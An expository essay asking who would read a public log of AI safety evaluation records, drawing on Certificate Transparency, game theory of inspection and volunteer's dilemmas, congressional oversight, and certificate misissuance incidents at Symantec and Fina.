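# Who Would Monitor a Public Log of AI Safety Records

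## What domain owners do, and what an AI safety log would lack

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs listing the certificates by which browsers recognise websites. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the first specification, *Certificate Transparency* (2013), while working at Google. Anyone can read such a log, and nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. Several researchers have since proposed similar records for artificial intelligence, which would show what safety tests a developer ran on a model, how the model scored and who approved its release. Certificate logs depend on somebody reading them, and their designers expected the owner of the domain named in each certificate to do so, but an AI log has no obvious equivalent reader.

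When a browser opens a secure page, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organization that checks whether the applicant controls the domain. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust. If a trusted authority makes a mistake, or an attacker breaks into it, it may sign a certificate for a domain whose owner never asked for one. Such a certificate lets its holder pass off another server as the real site. This is one form of misissuance, and the other is breaking the industry's rules on how to issue certificates.

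### From request to reader

On its website, Certificate Transparency describes the process in steps, which in shortened form are:

1. The site's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the domain.
2. The authority creates a precertificate, which has the content of the final certificate plus a marker that stops browsers from accepting it. This gets round a deadlock, because the final certificate has to carry proof of logging and so something must enter the log before the certificate exists.
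3. The authority sends the precertificate to the logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate, signs it and delivers it to the owner.
5. A visitor's browser checks the certificate and the timestamps. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps, so an authority has little to gain by skipping the logs.
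6. A monitor fetches the new entries and looks for certificates that should not exist.

A monitor is a person, organisation or program that reads the content of entries. Monitoring is easy to confuse with more mechanical checking, which a program can do without understanding any of the entries.

### Checking the log and checking its entries

The mechanical check rests on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. The log's software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash stands for the entire list. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

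- hash of an entry d = H(0x00 ‖ d)
- hash of a pair = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator provides only the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an example of a log with seven entries, where the proof for the first entry, d0, consists of three hashes: b, h and l. The checker hashes d0 to get a, combines a with b to get g, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log. A similar proof shows that today's list still contains yesterday's list unchanged. This second proof needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 28 for 80 million entries.

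A program that checks only this is a log verifier. (The specifications call it an auditor, though it doesn't audit anyone's conduct.) Its well-known weakness is that it can't detect an operator showing different versions of the log to different people. To catch that, people have to compare the signed roots they received. If two roots conflict, the operator's signatures prove the fault.

None of this shows whether the entries are true. *Transparency Logs*, an article from transparency.dev, a project that maintains open-source log software, states that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." The article compares a log without monitors to security cameras whose footage nobody watches. The footage will help reconstruct a theft but won't stop one.

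Who can monitor a log depends on what it holds. Anyone can check the Go programming language's log of software packages for a package version listed with two different fingerprints. With the firmware log for the USB Armory device, anyone can rebuild the program from the listed source code and check that the result matches the logged version. Anyone can also use software to test whether a certificate follows the format rules, but only the domain's owner can judge whether they asked for it, because nothing in the certificate shows this.

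### What a domain owner brings

The owner is well placed to do this because it has four things at once: a stake, private knowledge, a narrow search and standing.

If a criminal imitates a bank's website, the bank's customers lose their passwords and the bank loses money and trust, so the bank has a reason to check the log. The bank also knows which certificates it requested, so it only has to compare that list with the certificates logged for its domain. An outside expert in cryptography would do worse at this than a junior employee of the bank, because the expert doesn't have the bank's list.

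The bank cares only about certificates that name its own domains, but Laurie, Messeri and Stradling require a monitor to inspect every new entry in each log it watches. Searching the log for the bank's names is not enough because, according to transparency.dev, a log cannot prove that a search returned all the matching entries. The bank can leave the monitoring to a subscription service and receive alerts only about its own domains.

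Standing is the recognised right to complain and to have the complaint acted on. For certificates, it comes from a separate rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on. Anyone may file a problem report about a certificate. The authority must accept reports around the clock, investigate, and send the complainant preliminary findings within 24 hours. If it obtains evidence that its check of domain control was unreliable, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours; for most other defects it has up to five days. Certificates with very short lifetimes are exempt because they soon expire anyway. Domain owners have the same right to report as anyone else, but they can also supply the decisive evidence that they never authorised the certificate.

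An authority that ignores the rules risks removal from the browsers' trusted lists. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge that the arrangement can still fail if the appropriate monitors have not looked or if the authority refuses to revoke the certificate.

### A sample AI safety entry

Nobody has settled what an entry in an AI safety log would contain. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, would have developers record evaluation results and their scope, the limitations known at sign-off, and approvals and waivers. An invented entry along those lines might read:

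| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Example-4, release version, with a hash of its weights |
| Evaluation | Ability to assist biological weapons development; 300 questions, run by the developer |
| Result | 38% of answers at expert level |
| Threshold | 50%, above which the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards |
| Safeguards | Filter on dangerous biology requests; closure of abusive accounts |
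| Approver | Head of safety, Example AI |
| Date | 12 October 2026 |

A stranger can check some of this. They can confirm that the result is below the threshold, compare the date with the release date, and see whether the 50% figure appears in the safety framework (the developer's published rules on what it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold). Software could do most of this checking.

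An outsider cannot tell from the result in an entry whether the developer ran the test as stated, tested the version it released, or ran the test ten times and logged the most convenient score. Research by Singh and colleagues, cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar case in which a leading lab tried 27 private variants of a model on a public ranking and then published the top scorer. An entry giving that score would have been accurate but misleading. On a test for dangerous abilities, a developer would be tempted to pick the lowest score instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly defines proper verification of developers' safety claims as work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) objects that developers ask the public to trust benchmark results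 without evidence when they release models, and recommends releasing the detailed records of test runs, with restrictions on access.

So the private knowledge exists, but the developer that wrote the entry is the one that has it. In the certificate system, the authority makes the claim, and the domain owner, whose interests are opposed to the authority's, has the facts to contradict it.

An AI safety log would also lack readers with a domain owner's stake in particular entries. If Example-4 does help someone to build a weapon, nobody could have named the victims in advance, so they could not have searched the log for the approval that would hurt them. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency, notes that people harmed by a system may be unable to detect or show that it is at fault, although they have the greater incentive to do so. A domain owner has both the incentive and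 the facts needed to do this.

The lack of a narrow search probably matters least. Monitors would have nothing like a domain name to filter by, but they would also have far fewer entries to read. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published safety frameworks since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and one person could plausibly read every approval they issued. But each entry would take much longer to judge than a certificate, and the reader would need to understand the test.

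A log does not give anyone standing to challenge what it records. Someone who doubted the 38% figure would need someone obliged to reply, a deadline and a remedy, and the certificate industry had to write these into its own rules. The remedy would also be harder to apply than it is for certificates. Replacing a certificate is routine, but withdrawing a model disrupts everyone who uses it, and a developer cannot recall a model whose weights the public has already downloaded. Certificates issued since March 2026 also expire within 200 days, which limits how long even an unnoticed mistake can last, whereas an approval for Example-4 would stand until someone reconsidered it.

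The *Claimant Model*, from the documentation of Google's log software Trillian, has four roles: someone makes a claim, someone relies on it, someone can verify it, and someone acts on false claims. In the table below, the middle column is Trillian's own example, and the last column applies the model to AI.

| Role | Certificates | AI safety approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Certificate authority | AI developer |
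| Believer | Browser | Customers, governments, the public |
| Verifier | Domain owner | Nobody outside the developer, by default |
| Arbiter | Browser maker | Whoever the law or a contract appoints |

Trillian adds that if a claim has several parts, the verifiers must together be able to check all of them. The claim "This model is safe to release under our framework" has at least four parts: the test took place as described, it measures the relevant danger, the threshold is set correctly, and the safeguards work.

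Hardware could settle the first of these. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that uses secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that even its operator cannot look into. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test on the model, and the hardware signs a statement binding the hashes of both to the result. The signed statement then goes into a public log, so a user can later confirm that the model answering their questions is the one that got that score. The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a compressed version of Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor.

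Computing overhead has since become less of an obstacle. In November 2026 Trask and colleagues, half of them at Google, reported running the company's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private safety prompts inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100 processor. They put the overhead below 5%. The prompts came from the industry consortium MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. Their design sends the results to the evaluator and doesn't use a public log. If Example AI had used such a system and logged the signed statement, a stranger could believe the 38% but would still have to trust that the 300 questions were good.

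### What exists now

Proposals for AI audit trails go back at least to 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) urged standards bodies to develop requirements for them in safety-critical uses of AI. Ojewale and colleagues have since built an open-source software library for creating audit trails. Their trail is tamper-evident and records approvals and waivers as separate entries, but it serves internal reviewers and authorized outside overseers.

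*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep registries of advanced models. Developers would register a model before deployment, report their test results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Businesses using a model would have to verify that it was registered, which is the nearest thing in these proposals to a browser refusing an unlogged certificate. But each registry would be largely confidential, so its reader would be the government that runs it.

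Other work records what AI systems do while they run. *Right to History* (2026) applies certificate-style logs to the actions of AI agents on a computer. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents Beshane's prototype, which issues a signed receipt each time a policy check allows or blocks a request. The prototype can seal 100,000 of these records in about a tenth of a second. Beshane notes that the records stay with the company, and that unless an outsider keeps copies of the signed summaries, whoever holds the signing key could maintain two versions of the records.

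These are all proposals, prototypes or private records. None is a running public log of AI safety approvals, although one may exist elsewhere.

The public does get documents on developers' websites, but developers differ widely in what they commit to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' commitments to share evaluation results, and the scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic, which promised public summaries, scored highest. Google DeepMind, which said only that it aims to inform governments in certain serious cases, scored 43%.

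Nor are the documents fixed. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and found nine files that a developer had replaced with changed text under the same web address or version label. Law only partly addresses this. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework with a justification within thirty days, and the European Union's code of practice has signatories send each update to its AI Office, but neither obliges a developer to list what changed. By Zhu's strict measure, developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes; by a lenient one, which gives credit for naming the general class of commitment, they missed 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. (A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed about a third of it row by row,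 with no second human coder, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

If developers had entered those frameworks in a public log, a log verifier could have caught the nine replaced files by comparing hashes. To find the weakened commitments, Zhu had to write a codebook and trace 710 commitments from one version to the next.

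## Economic theory: when anyone has reason to read a public record

Zhu traced those commitments for a research paper, and anyone who relies on the frameworks can now use the results without doing the work. Economists call it free riding when people leave a task to others because everyone benefits no matter who does it. If enough people reason this way, nobody does the task.

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of politics on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will often get its way against a much larger group whose members each have a little, because the members of the large group leave the effort to one another. A group can overcome this by rewarding the members who contribute with something the others don't get, or one member may gain enough from the task to make doing it alone worthwhile. A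 bank looking for forged certificates in its own name is an example of the second case.

### What one reader gains

A short calculation shows when it pays to read an entry in a log. Let:

- p be the chance that the entry hides a violation
- V be the value to society of catching that violation
- s be the share of that value that reaches one particular reader
- c be the cost of reading the entry properly

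Reading is worthwhile for society when p × V is greater than c, but for the reader only when p × s × V is greater than c.

Suppose that one entry in twenty hides a violation, that catching it is worth $10 million to society, and that reading an entry properly takes $20,000 of an expert's time. (The figures in this section's examples are all invented.) Society can expect to gain 5% of $10 million, or $500,000, from each reading, which is 25 times the cost. A research group that receives 1% of the benefit can expect only $5,000, so it would lose $15,000.

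Reading the log is worthwhile for society once the violation rate exceeds c/V, and for the group once it exceeds c/(s × V). With these figures, the thresholds are 0.2% for society and 20% for the group. Between those rates, the log goes unread even though reading it would be worth the cost to society.

A domain owner, by contrast, can save money by monitoring. If a forged certificate would cost a bank $1 million, and the chance of one appearing in a given year is one in a thousand, the bank can expect to save $1,000 a year by watching for one. A service that sends it alerts for $100 is therefore worth buying, even though the chance of a violation is far lower than in the AI example.

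Voters are more like the research group. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out that when some citizens study what politicians do, their oversight also benefits citizens who don't, so there is likely to be too little of it.

### The inspection game

So far p has been fixed. In practice a developer decides whether to violate its own rules based partly on whether it expects anyone to read the entry. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

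*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the usual version of the inspection game, in which citizens choose whether to commit a crime and inspectors choose whether to inspect. The same game works with a developer and a reader. Let b be the reader's own reward for catching a violation, which is s × V from the earlier calculation plus any fee or prestige. Let g be what the developer gains from a violation, for example by releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, and let F be the penalty if a reader catches it. The game requires b > c and F > g.

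| | Reader reads | Reader doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | Developer: g − F; reader: b − c | Developer: g; reader: 0 |
| **Developer complies** | Developer: 0; reader: −c | Developer: 0; reader: 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the developer always complies, the reader saves money by not reading. Once the reader stops, the developer does better by violating. That makes reading worthwhile again, and the developer then does better by complying. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

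For the reader, reading brings in b with probability p and always costs c, so its expected payoff is p × b − c. Not reading pays nothing. The two are equal when

p = c/b

For the developer, let q be the chance that someone reads the entry. Violating then pays g − q × F and complying pays nothing, so the two are equal when

q = g/F

If reading costs $20,000 and the reward is $100,000, violations settle at 20%. The research group gets that reward from its 1% share of $10 million. If the reward rises to $1 million, violations settle at 2%.

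In the model, the size of the penalty does not affect how often developers commit violations. Suppose a violation gains the developer $1 million and the penalty is $10 million, so that readers look at 10% of entries. Doubling the penalty to $20 million would make developers more cautious, but readers respond by looking at only 5% of entries, which leaves the violation rate unchanged. Ishikawa and Fontanari credit this finding to the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that it is a mistake to treat a decision such as speeding as a gamble with fixed odds, because the police adjust to what drivers do. On this model, heavier fines under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, would save readers some work without making developers more honest.

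The simple game also assumes that readers always recognise a false entry when they look at it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) analyses a version in which an inspection catches a violation only with some probability, λ. Adding λ to the reader's side of the game above changes the violation rate to c/(λ × b). If readers spot half of the false entries they look at, the rate rises from 20% to 40%. If they spot only one in five, they never gain on balance from reading, even when every entry is false. For an AI log, λ would probably be low because outsiders can verify little of an entry, though signed results of the kind Schnabl and colleagues propose would raise it.

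### A log that works loses its readers

Suppose developers become much more honest and violations fall to 1% of entries. With a reward of $100,000, a reader can expect $1,000 from an entry that costs $20,000 to read. Readers paid only for the violations they catch will stop reading, even if violations are rare because the log deters them. Developers who notice will then have less to fear.

Blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers, have the same problem. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named it the verifier's dilemma. Miners, who run the computers that add new batches of transactions, are supposed to check the batches that other miners add. Checking takes computing time and earns nothing directly, so Luu and colleagues write that "rational miners are well-incentivized to accept unvalidated blockchains." *It Takes Two* (2024) notes that the temptation to skip checking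 is greatest when nearly everything in the ledger is valid.

This happened in Bitcoin in July 2015, when the ledger split into conflicting versions. In *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, a message to Bitcoin's developers, Wilcox (2015) relayed the official alert that many miners were building on batches they hadn't fully checked, and that this had let the invalid versions persist. These miners failed to fully check the ledger even though they had money at stake in it.

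The optimistic rollup, a newer kind of system, more closely resembles a safety log. It processes transactions away from the main blockchain and posts the results, which stand unless somebody disputes them within a set period, usually a week. One honest checker is enough to keep it safe. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *One Node, Two Roles* that the two largest rollups, Base and Arbitrum, let anyone check the results, but that being allowed to check doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Checkers earn nothing while every posted result is correct, and on Arbitrum they must also lock up a stake of at least 3,600 ether. A public AI log would likewise let anyone read it, but would not by itself pay anyone to do so.

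Paying checkers brings its own difficulty, which is that one operator can do the work once and collect several payments under different names. Anchuri and colleagues work out when a reward will support truly independent operators. Unless the total payout shrinks as more names join, the number of operators with one name each cannot exceed

1 + 2 × (cost of an extra name ÷ cost of running a node)

At Arbitrum's baseline settings, this limit is two. They find that requiring more computing for each extra name raises it to 29. A fund that paid ten readers of an AI log could likewise receive ten versions of one analysis. It would have trouble noticing, since independent readers may also agree because they are all right.

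*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) gives a more general proof of the dilemma. It shows that if checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment scheme has a stable outcome in which the party being checked and the checkers are all certain to be honest. If the other side is certain to be honest, a checker can report "success" without looking and collect the same pay. Somebody therefore has to supply a few failures for the checker to find. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found in simulations that deliberately inserting invalid batches helps, which in a safety log would mean planting test entries.

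Readers and violations may not return to equilibrium once disturbed. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated crime and inspection in populations where people copy others who are doing better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rose and fell in endless cycles. In smaller ones, chance eventually eliminated one of the strategies, and the size of the penalty did matter. Crime tended to die out when penalties were either high or barely above the gain from crime, and middling penalties gave the worst results.

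Their case of very scarce inspectors most resembles an AI log with a handful of readers. If crime started above c/b, inspecting was worthwhile, so inspectors kept at it and crime died out. If it started below, the few inspectors gave up before crime had grown enough to make inspecting worthwhile, and eventually everyone became a criminal. On this account, a log that opened with honest entries would be in more danger than one that opened with a scandal. But the result assumes that people only copy one another, so nobody can start inspecting again once the last inspector gives up. A newspaper or a safety institute can start again after a scandal, so permanent collapse seems unlikely, and a long period when nobody reads the log seems much more plausible.

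### Committing to read

The outcome changes if the reader can announce a strategy in advance and be bound by it, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call leadership. Suppose the reader commits to reading 11% of entries, chosen at random. The developer, who gains $1 million from a violation and faces a $10 million penalty, would then lose $100,000 on average by violating, so it always complies. Reading 11 of a hundred entries costs $220,000.

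Here the penalty has its usual effect again. With a penalty of $20 million, reading 6% of entries is enough, and the cost drops to $120,000. The reader's reward for a catch no longer matters, because there is nothing to catch.

The commitment is hard to keep because each reading costs $20,000 and turns up nothing. Paying readers by results makes it harder. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* deals with private enforcers who are paid for each detection. They can foresee that strong deterrence will cut their income, so they may not supply the level of monitoring the public wants. The economist Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument in 1980. Rewards for informants avoid part of this problem because informants already know about a violation, so the rewards don't have to cover routine reading. To get routine reading done, a funder would have to pay for the entries read and accept years of reports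 that found nothing wrong.

### When several people could read

The inspection game has one reader, but a public log has many potential readers, and one competent reading could serve them all. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of N people benefits if at least one of them does a task, but doing it takes effort.

Let b now be the benefit that each person gets when anyone reads the entry, and let c be the cost to whoever reads it. A person who reads gets b − c for certain. A person who doesn't read gets b unless all the others also stay away. If each person stays away with probability w, the two choices are equally good when

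b − c = b × (1 − w^(N−1)), which gives w = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody reads is w multiplied by itself N times, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). With c/b at 0.2, the results are:

| Potential readers | Chance that each one reads | Chance that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding potential readers raises the chance that nobody reads the log, because each person has more reason to leave the reading to others. That chance never exceeds c/b, however many people join, so if reading takes little effort relative to its benefit, someone will probably read the log even when a very large number of people could free-ride.

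Experiments support only part of this. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that researchers find individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but typically do not find that larger groups end up without a volunteer more often. The paper suggests that the effect of group size can be positive or negative when effort produces information only some of the time, as reading a technical document does. Several people trying may then be better than one. So the theory gives fairly good reason to think that each academic or journalist will do less if they believe others are watching, but weaker reason to think that a bigger audience leaves more entries unread.

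The table also assumes that people can't coordinate. The game has other equilibria, in which one known person always reads and everyone else relies on them. Domain owners reach this arrangement without having to coordinate, because the name on a certificate identifies who should look at it. Readers of an AI log would have to agree on a rota or appoint someone, and would then need a way to know that the appointed reader was reading.

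### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied a similar choice in the United States Congress, which has to oversee government agencies without reading everything they produce. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two methods in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines, on its own initiative, a sample of what agencies do. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and waits to hear from them.

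McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was sensibly relying on alarms, whereas earlier scholars had seen few patrols and concluded that it was neglecting its job. Complainants spend the time and money needed to find the problem, and laws are often so vague that Congress may not recognise a violation until someone objects. An agency that expects complaints may also behave better from the start.

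Reading every entry in a log of AI approvals is a patrol, whereas Certificate Transparency can rely on something closer to alarms from domain owners. A complaint procedure could work tolerably well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is little use when an AI helps someone make a biological weapon, because the first complaint could come from a hospital already treating victims.

Later work has found other weaknesses in alarms, and Cameron and Gordon collect several of them. The first is that people tend not to report errors in their own favor. Students protest when a teaching assistant marks them too low but not when the mark is too high, and an agency's clients object to benefits wrongly refused but not to benefits wrongly granted. An AI developer's customers would probably complain about a safety filter that blocked legitimate biology work, but hardly ever about one that let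 too much through.

Complainants who object too often can also lose their credibility. In American courts, a judge's dissent can alert the Supreme Court to a ruling that departs from its doctrine. Research by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec suggests that if the judge's views are too extreme, the judge dissents in too many marginal cases and the Supreme Court learns to ignore the dissents. A campaign group that objected to every approval in a log would run the same risk.

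The third weakness is that some alarms are hard to check. Cameron and Gordon think that a politician's electoral opponent is a useful watchdog because the opponent gains from exposing any mistake, whatever the policy. But voters have to be able to verify the accusation with almost no effort, or the incumbent can dismiss it as fake. A contradiction between two entries in an AI log would be that easy to verify, but a claim that an evaluation used weak questions would not be unless the reader making it could show the questions.

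Cameron and Gordon also warn that when voters can see what a politician does but not what results from it, the politician may choose the popular action over the right one. Readers of an AI log would be in roughly the same position, since the log would show tests and approvals long before anyone knew how the model turned out. A developer that expected attentive readers might spend its effort on the tests they recognised and neglect less familiar dangers.

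An alarm also achieves nothing if nobody responds. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that scholars knew much more about the procedures for alerting legislators than about whether individual legislators then act. Legislators can benefit from responding, which is some reason for optimism. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes oversight set off by an alarm as the kind that gets headlines, while routine monitoring takes time and wins few votes.

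Even so, Congress patrols more than a simple account of effort and reward would suggest. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) write that committees devote considerable resources to monitoring agencies, partly because it makes them look good to interest groups and constituents. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But committees have permanent staff and legal powers, which a volunteer reading a log does not have.

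### Reputation, duty and conviction

People read public records even when they have no direct stake in them, which the models above don't explain well. One possible motive is reputation. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), commentators gain reputation whenever they correctly say whether an AI system is safe. They can pay to investigate and learn the answer for certain, or they can guess.

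A reputation for accuracy gives commentators little reason to investigate when nearly all systems are safe, because they can call every system safe without checking and be right nearly every time. Investigating improves on that guess only when a system is unsafe. If the reputational benefit is $100,000 and investigating costs $20,000, it is worthwhile only if more than 20% of systems are unsafe, the same threshold as in the inspection game. A journalist who would become famous for exposing one false safety claim has more reason to investigate, because the reward for that catch could be much larger than the reward for a routine correct verdict. The larger reward raises b and so lowers the violation rate at which reading the record is worthwhile, though never to zero.

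Reputation also affects developers' choices. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* Developers could make safe or unsafe products, and users could follow a reliable news source for a small fee, follow a worthless free one, or ignore the news. The only penalty for making unsafe products was losing customers. Reliable reporting often led developers to make safe products. Users then stopped paying for the news and adopted every product, so unsafe products returned and reliable reporting became valuable again.

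The outcome of the simulation by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues depended heavily on its starting point. From 38.6% of the starting points they tried, it ended with every product unsafe and no users. Their model covers only dangers that fall on the user of a product. Customers have a reason to avoid a chatbot that leaks their conversations, but much less reason to leave a developer whose model might help a stranger build a weapon, so reputation probably disciplines developers least where the most people could be harmed.

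The calculation can also include professional duty and conviction. An employee whose job is to read entries gets paid whether or not they find anything, and a campaigner may value the reading in itself. If this benefit is d, reading is worthwhile when p × b + d is greater than c, and the violation rate at which it becomes worthwhile drops from c/b to (c − d)/b. With a cost of $20,000 and a reward of $100,000, a d of $15,000 lowers that rate from 20% to 5%. If d is greater than $20,000, the person reads even when there are no violations.

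An academic can get a similar benefit from a by-product of the reading, a published study. Zhu's study would have been publishable, though less striking, even if the developers had described all their changes accurately. The prospect of publication gives an academic a reason to read a set of documents once, but a journal is less likely to want the same study every six months.

Salaried staff are the most likely to keep reading through years when they find nothing, provided their employer doesn't cut the budget as a result. People who read out of conviction cost a funder less, but they have usually made up their minds about the developers already. They may be the most willing to keep reading harmless entries, and also the most inclined to report one as a violation.

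## Incident records and measurements: who catches bad certificates

According to the theory so far, domain owners should be the most dependable readers of certificate logs, since each stands to lose money if a criminal gets a certificate in its name. In the more than ten years that the logs have existed, domain owners have found some bad certificates but overlooked others for months. One of the owners that overlooked them was a company that runs a monitoring service. People with no connection to the domain made some of the best-known discoveries.

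### Two discoveries about Symantec

In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Google was unusually well placed to respond. It owned the domain and made the Chrome browser, so it could threaten to stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) gives Google's account of what followed. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge, covering five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Google's staff then searched the logs for a few minutes and found several more. Symantec audited itself again and announced another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

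Those 2,458 certificates had no domain owner who could have looked for them. The owners of the 76 domains had a reason to look, but the list of certificates for those domains came from Symantec's audit, not from the owners' complaints. Many of the owners would have found nothing in a log anyway, because Chrome then required logging only for a premium type of certificate.

Andrew Ayer made the next discovery about Symantec by accident. He had founded SSLMate, which sells a monitoring service called Cert Spotter. According to his account in *Alum Adventures*, he set up a web page to demonstrate the service using the certificates for example.com. ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names, owns that domain and keeps it for use in documentation. Ayer then forgot about the page.

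Six months later Ayer looked at it again and saw four new certificates from Symantec. Three named a South Korean company, Crosscert, as the holder. The fourth was for products.example.com, which was odd because the domain has no products. He searched the logs for similar certificates and found 104 more, almost 100 of which named a company called "test" in "Test, South Korea".

Ayer could tell that the certificates were strange but not whether ICANN had asked for them, so he wrote to ICANN's security team. The team confirmed that ICANN had not, and in January 2017 he published all 108 certificates on a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The investigation found that Symantec had let four other organisations check applicants on its behalf with hardly any supervision. The browsers phased out their trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor,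 DigiCert.

Ayer, an outsider, noticed the bad certificates, and ICANN, the domain's owner, supplied one decisive fact by email. An outsider could also notice a suspicious entry in an AI safety log, but would have no equivalent of ICANN to write to, only the developer that wrote the entry.

Ayer has kept finding faults. He reports that the logs helped him find problems at two more authorities in September 2017, and that companies' interest in Cert Spotter had surged by the end of that year. *The Story Behind Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* (2023) explains how he detected the fault behind 645 certificates that didn't work in Chrome or Safari. SSLMate also found a batch of GoDaddy certificates from May 2025 that could fail in Safari.

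Nobody had to commission these discoveries. SSLMate already downloads the logs to serve its subscribers, so looking for other faults takes relatively little extra work, and each fault it publishes advertises the service. In the inspection game, its paying customers have lowered c, the cost of reading, and publicity has raised b, the reward for a catch.

### The certificates Cloudflare missed

Cloudflare provides security and delivery services to many websites. It operates certificate logs and a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. One of its best-known services, at the internet address 1.1.1.1, looks up the numerical addresses behind domain names for millions of devices.

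Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's did.

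Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing the certificates. Its system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, the company's filters were too weak to pick out the bad ones, and its staff couldn't review so many certificates by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

More than eighteen months after the first certificate, outsiders noticed. Cloudflare still took two days to understand what they were telling it:

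| Time in September 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st, 05:23 | Someone posts about the certificates on the forum Hacker News |
| 2nd, 04:50 | An outsider reports them through Cloudflare's channel for security flaws, and staff misjudge the report |
| 3rd, 02:35 | A second report arrives the same way, and staff misjudge that too |
| 3rd, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a report on a public mailing list |
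| 3rd, 11:33 | Cloudflare replies on the list |
| 3rd, 12:08 | Cloudflare declares an incident |
| 4th, morning | Fina finishes revoking the certificates |

The private reports had no effect, but the public one drew a reply in 34 minutes. A reader of an AI log might therefore publish a finding as well as send it to the developer. Ferry and Valadon (2026) also reported significant difficulty reaching certificate owners when they sent thousands of emails about certificates whose secret keys had leaked onto the internet. A fifth of the valid certificates had been exposed for more than two years.

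In one of the public reports, *Incident Report*, Youfu Zhang (2025) listed three certificates that were still valid and argued that their holders were very unlikely to have proved control of such a famous address. As with example.com, the owner then confirmed the outsider's suspicion, when a Cloudflare employee said the company had not given permission.

After Zhang's report became public, other people began going through Fina's certificates. One noticed a certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Another participant, Wayne, found certificates for addresses on private networks and for domain names with spaces in them, but said he wasn't going to check who owned every name. Watson Ladd flagged one more, but wrote that he was only suspicious and wished he had a legitimate certificate to compare it with.

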